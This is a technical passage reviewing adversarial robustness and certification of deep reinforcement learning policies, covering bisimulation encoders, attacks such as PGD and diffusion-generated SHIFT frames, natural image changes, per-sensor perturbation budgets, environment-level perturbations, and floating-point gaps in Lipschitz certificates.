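Suppose the predicted next vectors are always 5% further apart than the current ones. At gamma = 0.99, each target is 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395 times the current distance. If the encoder matches its targets and the predictions grow with it, the encoding explodes, with distances about 48 times as large after 100 rounds. If the predictions are no further apart than the current vectors, each round shrinks the distances by at least 1%, and the encoding collapses.

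The true metric cannot explode. Its largest possible value is (R_max − R_min)/(1 − gamma), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, which gives 100 for rewards between 0 and 1 and gamma at 0.99. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore restrict every vector, including the predicted ones, to a ball with half this value as its radius:

‖φ(s)‖ ≤ (R_max − R_min)/(2·(1 − gamma)).

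If a vector is too long, they scale it back to the surface of the ball, so no two vectors can be more than 100 apart in this example. They also prove that the metric defined by the learned dynamics exists and is unique if the predictions stay within a suitable bounded set.

The constraint stabilises training but provides no useful Lipschitz bound, because it limits the length of the vectors and not how fast they change. A tiny change in the pixels could still move a vector from one side of the ball to the other, a distance of 100.

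Collapse needs a different remedy, because mapping every state to the same vector is the correct solution when the policy never earns a reward. A policy acting on that vector can't tell the states apart, so the agent may never learn how to earn a reward.

For deterministic dynamics, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a simple relation:

average distance = average difference in reward/(1 − gamma).

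Both averages run over pairs of states drawn independently from those the policy visits in the long run. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 in one state out of 10,000 and 0 elsewhere. Two random states then differ in reward with probability about 0.0002, and at gamma = 0.99 their average distance is 0.02. If the agent improves until it earns the reward half the time, the average distance rises to 50. The vectors must therefore spread out by a factor of 2,500 while the policy that acts on them is still learning.

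To prevent collapse, they add two sources of information that do not depend on the task's reward. The agent receives an extra reward where its predictions are poor, which encourages it to explore. Another network must also be able to infer the agent's action from two consecutive vectors, so the encoder has to keep information about whatever the agent can influence.

They tested these changes in a version of CartPole that gives a reward only when the pole is within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's vectors exploded and it failed to learn the task. With the norm constraint, it learned the task as well as SAC. When the researchers appended random inputs, SAC failed too, but DBC with the constraint and the exploration reward succeeded. In a version of Mountain Car with random inputs, neither the constraint nor the exploration reward was enough on its own.

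On two image-based tasks, the modified method did better than DBC both with and without videos playing in the background. It learned slightly faster than SAC with the videos, but did slightly worse than SAC on the running task without them.

Like the Pong policy that never moves its paddle, a collapsed encoder passes every robustness test, so reports on an encoder's sensitivity need to include the unattacked return.

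### Attacks on a bisimulation-style encoder

*ReRoGCRL* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested SimSR encoders against adversarial perturbations. The agents control a robot arm and observe both its state and a goal. In FetchReach, the simplest of four tasks, the arm must move its gripper to a given point. The agent earns 1 for each step at the goal and 0 otherwise. With 50 steps and gamma at 0.98, the discounted return is at most about 32.

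The attack can alter the state, the goal or both, changing each input by up to 0.1. It moves the encoder's vector towards the vector of a reference input, a copy of the true input with the signs of the state, the goal or both reversed. The three choices of what to alter and the three choices of reference input give nine variants, and a comparison between agents is fair only if the agents face the same variant.

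The table compares agents when the attacker alters only the state and the reference reverses only the state. The algorithms DDPG and GoFar both learn from recorded data here. Each entry is the lower of the returns under a one-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack, with the unattacked return in brackets.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with SimSR | GoFar | GoFar with SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | 6.1 (29.9) | 27.2 (29.9) | 27.5 (27.8) | 28.0 (27.9) |
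| FetchPick | 11.0 (14.8) | 15.7 (16.8) | 17.1 (21.0) | 16.1 (17.4) |
| FetchPush | 8.7 (12.8) | 10.5 (12.6) | 11.7 (18.4) | 12.4 (14.2) |
| FetchSlide | 0.0 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.0 (2.6) | 0.6 (1.7) |

The largest gain was on FetchReach, where SimSR raised DDPG's return under attack from about 6 to 27. The paper's summary of its defences shows a larger gap, from 1.9 to 27.2, but the 1.9 comes from an attack whose reference also reverses the goal. GoFar gained almost nothing on FetchReach because it already resisted the attack. On FetchPick, GoFar with SimSR scored lower than plain GoFar with and without an attack.

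Random noise would not have revealed DDPG's weakness, because uniform noise with the same limit of 0.1 reduced its return on FetchReach only from 29.9 to 28.9.

The figure of 6 for plain DDPG needs checking. In the paper's appendix, the attacker uses the same reference but may alter the goal as well as the state, and DDPG's return is about 27. An attacker who may also alter the goal can always leave it alone, so a well-run attack should do at least as much damage as the state-only one. Several other results for the two settings are identical to two decimal places, including the spread between runs, which suggests that the tables share some data. If 27 is also the right figure for the state-only attack, SimSR's gain on FetchReach disappears. Yin and colleagues have published their code, so others can repeat the test.

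Even if the gain is real, bisimulation alone does not explain it. DDPG trained on attacked observations, without SimSR, scored 27.7 on FetchReach under the one-step attack and 28.0 under PGD.

Yin and colleagues point out that most pairs of states in these tasks have the same reward of 0, so rewards give a bisimulation loss little information. They replace the difference in reward with a difference in sensitivity. To compute it, they perturb each of two inputs, divide the resulting change in the encoder's vector by the size of the perturbation, and take the difference between the two ratios. This term resembles a Lipschitz penalty, but it doesn't limit the encoder's sensitivity, because it is zero whenever the two ratios are equal, even if both are 1,000.

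With this term, the returns under the paper's own attack matched the unattacked returns in seven of eight cases, again to two decimal places and including the spread. Any real change to the observations should alter the return at least slightly, as random noise did. The attack may therefore have left the observations unchanged, for example because the encoder's gradient was zero at the starting point. An attack that needs no gradients, such as a learned adversary, would show whether the agents are robust or only hard for this method to attack.

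The attack also aims only to move the output of the network's first layer, which may not be the most effective way to lower the return. The other encoder studies described here tested backgrounds and appended noise, not attacks, so they don't show how encoders would perform under a more effective attack.

SimSR's return of 27 is therefore a measured result for two attacks, averaged over five training runs, and not a guarantee.

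## Checking what a valid certificate leaves uncovered

A policy can fail even if its certificate is correct. The proof covers only a stated set of perturbations, usually at the observations someone chose to examine, and usually assumes the network computes in exact arithmetic. A certifier can check each of these limits.

### Ordinary changes to the picture

A norm ball, the set of all perturbations up to size epsilon, leaves out many changes that a person would call small. Suppose the ball in Pong is 150 grey levels brighter than the background. Shifting the frame sideways by one pixel changes some pixels at the edge of the Pong ball by 150 levels, so an l-infinity certificate would need an epsilon of 150/255 to cover the shift. An epsilon that large also covers frames with the Pong ball erased, and no policy that plays well could ignore that change.

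*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested six such changes on a plain DQN agent and on agents trained with SA-DQN and Radial. The table gives the share of the score range each agent lost, where 1 means it fell to the lowest possible score.

| Change | Pong: plain | SA-DQN | Radial | BankHeist: plain | SA-DQN | Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
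| Brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Rotation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rotation was 3 degrees in Pong and 1.4 degrees in BankHeist, and the shifts were one or two pixels. None of these results contradicts a certificate. The brightness change in Pong, for example, multiplied every pixel value by 1.7 and added 40 grey levels, whereas SA-DQN and Radial agents usually train against changes of one grey level.

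Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training makes agents less robust to natural changes than plain training does. The table doesn't show this, because nearly every agent collapsed, and blur did less harm to the SA-DQN agents than to the plain ones. Varying the strength of each change gives better evidence. Brightening the image by 3.1 to 20 grey levels made an adversarially trained agent collapse but hardly affected a plain one. A certificate could rule out part of this failure, since brightening every pixel by five levels stays within an l-infinity epsilon of 5/255.

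To cover rotations and shifts, a certifier would have to bound the network's output over the parameters of the change, such as every angle up to 3 degrees, instead of over a norm ball. Another option is to repair the frame before the policy sees it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model and recent frames to reconstruct the true frame. In Pong, brightness changes, blur, a 1-degree rotation and a one-pixel shift reduced a plain DQN's score to −20 or −21, while an agent with DMBP scored between 14.6 and 20. After further training on rotated and shifted frames, DMBP also handled a 3-degree rotation, but these are all test results and don't prove that the defence will work on other frames.

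### Realistic frames that show the wrong state

Sun and colleagues then built an attack, SHIFT, that changes what the picture means. In a driving simulator, it can remove a pedestrian from a crossing. The attack has three parts:

- A diffusion model, trained on unattacked runs, generates a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions.
- The gradient of the victim's Q-values steers that frame towards one that makes the agent choose a bad action for the true state.
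- An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal frames, pulls the result back towards something realistic.

SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so it changes a few objects and leaves the rest of the scene in place. SHIFT-I generates each frame from those the agent has already seen, which creates a consistent but imaginary run. For example, the agent may see itself driving past a crossing it has not reached. The attacker needs to know the true state and the agent's policy and defences.

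The table shows average scores when SHIFT attacked every step. Without an attack, a plain DQN scored 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator.

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | Driving, SHIFT-O | Driving, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
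| WocaR | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with a policy trained to act cautiously when the true state is uncertain. Ordinary attacks barely affect such defences. DP-DQN still scored 29.0 in Freeway under a PGD attack of 15/255. That attack made the frames visibly noisy, while SHIFT's frames looked clean. SHIFT-O was much weaker when it attacked only a quarter of the steps, and DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway under that attack.

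Neither Korkmaz nor Sun and colleagues tested a policy with a certified Lipschitz bound. Sun and colleagues mention one, the SortNet policy of Nie and colleagues, but only in their survey of earlier work. There is little reason to expect such a policy to resist SHIFT. If a frame convincingly shows the ball in another place, a good policy should move the paddle there, however smooth the network is. Even a perfect bisimulation encoder would fail in the same way.

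The remedy therefore needs information from outside the frame. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish between one frame and the next. A detector with enough information about the scene might detect this, although two standard detectors missed it in Freeway. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but its imaginary run drifts away from the real one, so a single trusted frame or a second sensor could reveal the attack.

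### Whether the right action changes

CAR-DQN makes the opposite assumption, that realistic perturbations do not change the best action. Li and colleagues formalise this as the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP (ISA-MDP), in which the adversary may show only observations that are within epsilon of the true state and have the same best action as it.

The restriction provably matters only within epsilon of states where two actions tie for best or where a jump in the Q-values changes the best action. The estimated share of states affected is roughly epsilon^d, where d is the number of dimensions of the state.

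This estimate is too low for most tasks with continuous Q-values, because ties have to separate the regions where different actions are best. In two dimensions, ties therefore form a line, and the estimate would be right only if they occurred at isolated points. If a straight line crosses a unit square parallel to one side, the states within 0.01 of it cover 2% of the square, not 0.01² = 0.01%.

SHIFT also deliberately breaks the assumption by showing the agent frames that call for a different action. This made CAR-DQN, which resists PGD attacks, lose nearly every point in Pong. The assumption is reasonable for a change of one grey level in Pong, but it doesn't hold when an attacker can redraw the frame.

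Certifying that an action stays the same makes sense only for perturbations that leave the right action unchanged. If epsilon is large enough to include perturbations that change the right action, the certificate requires the policy to ignore differences it should respond to.

### A budget tied to a loss of return

Most papers use one epsilon for every input and every state, although some inputs matter far more than others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added a constant error to one of Hopper's 11 sensor readings at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's rotation speed cut the average return from 3,548 to 415. The same error in the torso's height cut the return to 1,094, while in the torso's angle it had no visible effect. The test used only positive, constant errors, so it does not prove that errors in the angle are harmless.

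The same epsilon also harms some policies much more than others. On HalfCheetah with an epsilon of 0.15, the strongest of four attacks lowered a plain PPO agent's discounted return of 422 by 321. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty lost only 10.

Chen and colleagues instead let the user state a tolerated loss of discounted return, β, and look for the largest budgets that respect it. Each reading i has its own budget r_i(s) in each state s. The exact problem is intractable because the attack changes which states the policy visits. They approximate the loss with a quadratic formula, averaged over unattacked runs, and add a penalty for changing the policy's output. The solution is

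r_i(s) = (κ − |g_i(s)|)/M_i(s).

Here g_i(s) measures how fast a small error in the reading changes the expected outcome, and M_i(s) measures how fast that effect grows with the error. The constant κ is the same for all readings and states, and is set so that the estimated loss equals β. With κ = 0.5, a reading with |g| = 0.1 and M = 2 gets a budget of 0.2, while one with |g| = 0.3 and M = 4 gets 0.05.

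The experiments covered three robots, four training methods and four tolerances (β). The largest loss under four attacks stayed within β in 37 of the 48 cases. Seven of the 11 failures occurred on Walker2d, where the plain PPO agent lost 106 with a tolerance of 40. These budgets are useful for testing, but they don't guarantee that the loss stays within β. The paper proves a limit on how far the loss can exceed β. With the plain PPO agent's settings on Hopper (gamma = 0.99) and advantages (differences between an action's value and the average value) of at most 1, that limit is about 3.3 million.

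A policy can also lose little discounted return but much of its total reward, because discounting gives little weight to later steps. On Hopper with a tolerance of 40, the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty lost at most 31 in discounted return, but one of the attacks cut its total reward per episode from 3,203 to 1,198. A user who cares about the whole episode should state the tolerance in total reward.

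The method measures only how much error the policy can tolerate, so a certifier still has to get the expected errors from the sensor's specifications or from assumptions about an attacker, and compare them with the policy's tolerance at every reading.

A Lipschitz certificate can use a separate error budget for each reading if the certifier rescales the inputs. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 0.5 on two readings, with budgets of 0.01 and 0.2. Its output changes by at most 3 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.13, whereas a uniform budget of 0.2 would allow a change of up to 0.7. The certifier does this calculation only once if the budgets are fixed, but must repeat it in every state if they vary with the state.

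### Changes to the world

In the SA-MDP, the adversary alters only the observation. If a person moves a chair, however, the true state changes and the robot sees the new room correctly. A certificate can still show that a pixel error won't change the robot's action in that room, but the action may be wrong.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. One policy controlled both cooks. Before the game began, the attacker could make up to three changes, such as placing an onion or a dish on a counter, or putting onions in a pot. These arrangements can all arise in normal play. The attacker used the policy's gradients to find changes that made the policy's usual actions less likely.

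The table gives average scores over the paper's six kitchens.

| Training | Usual kitchen | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Radial | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting states | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Randomly placed objects cut the standard agent's score by almost 90%, so this failure does not require an attacker. Radial helped a little but greatly reduced the score in the usual kitchen. Its training covered numerical errors of up to 1/255 in the input, not randomly placed objects.

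BAT, Wang and Liu's method, first trains the agent to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the usual one. It then trains the agent further with reinforcement learning in a mixture of both. The first stage matters because an agent that never completes a soup gets no reward to learn from. BAT did best in all three conditions, but its score still fell by more than half with chosen objects.

Before relying on a certificate, a user should list how the real environment may differ from the simulator, and check both the score and the certification rate from starting states that reflect those differences. The experiments used a simple two-dimensional game, so they do not show how large the effect would be for a physical robot.

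### States that clean runs never reach

Action certification rates usually come from clean runs, in which nobody attacks the agent. Suppose 99.9% of the actions in such runs have a proof. If each step of a 1,000-step run has a 0.1% chance of lacking one, independently of the other steps, the chance that the whole run is certified is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The other 63% of runs contain at least one action that an adversary might be able to change. If the adversary does, the agent may enter a state that no clean run reached, where the measured rate does not apply. On average, the proof covers only the first 632 steps. To certify 90% of runs from start to finish, the rate would have to be about 99.99%.

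The calculation assumes that uncertified steps are spread evenly. If they came in groups of ten, only about 10% of runs would contain any, but the groups might fall at the moments that matter most, such as when the ball reaches the paddle. The 63% is the share of runs without a complete proof. An attacker may be able to spoil fewer runs than that, since many uncertified actions may be safe.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that when observations have many dimensions, no training method can make a policy choose the same action for both observations in every similar pair. They write that training for consistent actions makes successful attacks rarer but no less harmful.

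Chen and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the change in visited states matters. Their penalty for changing the policy's output is meant to account for this change. Without the penalty, the loss exceeded the tolerance in all 24 cases they tested. For the plain PPO agent on HalfCheetah, with a tolerance of 20, removing the penalty raised the loss from 17 to 285. Removing it also generally allows larger perturbations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of visiting different states.

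With a global Lipschitz bound, a certifier can handle unfamiliar states by checking the margin while the agent runs. When the margin is too small, the system could stop or hand control to a simpler controller, if that is safe in the current state. Measuring the certification rate on attacked runs also helps, but it covers only the states those attacks reach.

Belaire and colleagues instead propose an agent that estimates which true states could have produced the observation and prefers actions that would lose little in any of the likely states. The method aims to limit the damage after an attack succeeds, but it does not certify the action.

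### Rounding errors

Proofs about Lipschitz bounds usually treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can introduce a relative error of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a network adds 1,000,000 to each action's score and later subtracts it, the margin between scores of 0.80 and 0.79 disappears, because float32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart and both scores come back as 0.8125.

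Because of rounding, the network that actually runs has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be as close as the number format allows and still give outputs that differ by a fixed step, so using a larger L does not make the proof valid.

Rounding can also affect the program that computes the certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network that multiplies its input by a tiny weight to get one score and by the negative of that weight to get the other, so its preferred output flips when the input changes sign. An earlier certifier rounded this network's Lipschitz bound down to zero, which implies that no perturbation could change the output. The verified certifier uses exact fractions and gives a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹².

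Using exact fractions prevents rounding errors in the certificate's calculation, but not in the network's. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from the verified certifier on three image classifiers. For normally trained networks, false certificates appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual radii, Murray found none among the certified test images.

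Murray then tampered with the networks as in the example above, adding a large constant in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Constants do not affect a Lipschitz bound, so the certifier's results hardly changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On two other datasets, Murray refuted 204 and 370 certificates. A user who receives a policy from someone else should therefore check the size of its internal values as well as its Lipschitz bound.

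Murray's corrected rule subtracts the possible rounding errors from the margin:

margin − L·epsilon − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here L bounds how fast the margin itself changes, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the observed input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within epsilon. In the earlier Pong example, the margin was 0.06 and a perturbation could shrink it by 0.028, so the certificate still holds if the two rounding errors add up to less than 0.032. The proof also requires checking that no value exceeds the largest number the format can hold.

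The corrected certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and it took milliseconds per input. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network's outputs with those of a more precise run recovered most of them. With 16-bit numbers, the error limits became too large for useful certificates, which matters for a robot that runs a compressed policy to save memory.

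The method covers fully connected networks with activations that add no rounding error, such as ReLU. It would need to be extended to handle a convolutional Pong policy or one with smooth activations. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is not verified.

Layers with a built-in Lipschitz bound need a similar correction. The proof for a Sandwich layer assumes that AAᵀ + BBᵀ equals the identity matrix exactly, but the stored matrices satisfy this only up to rounding. A certifier should calculate the difference from the final weights and add its effect to the bound.
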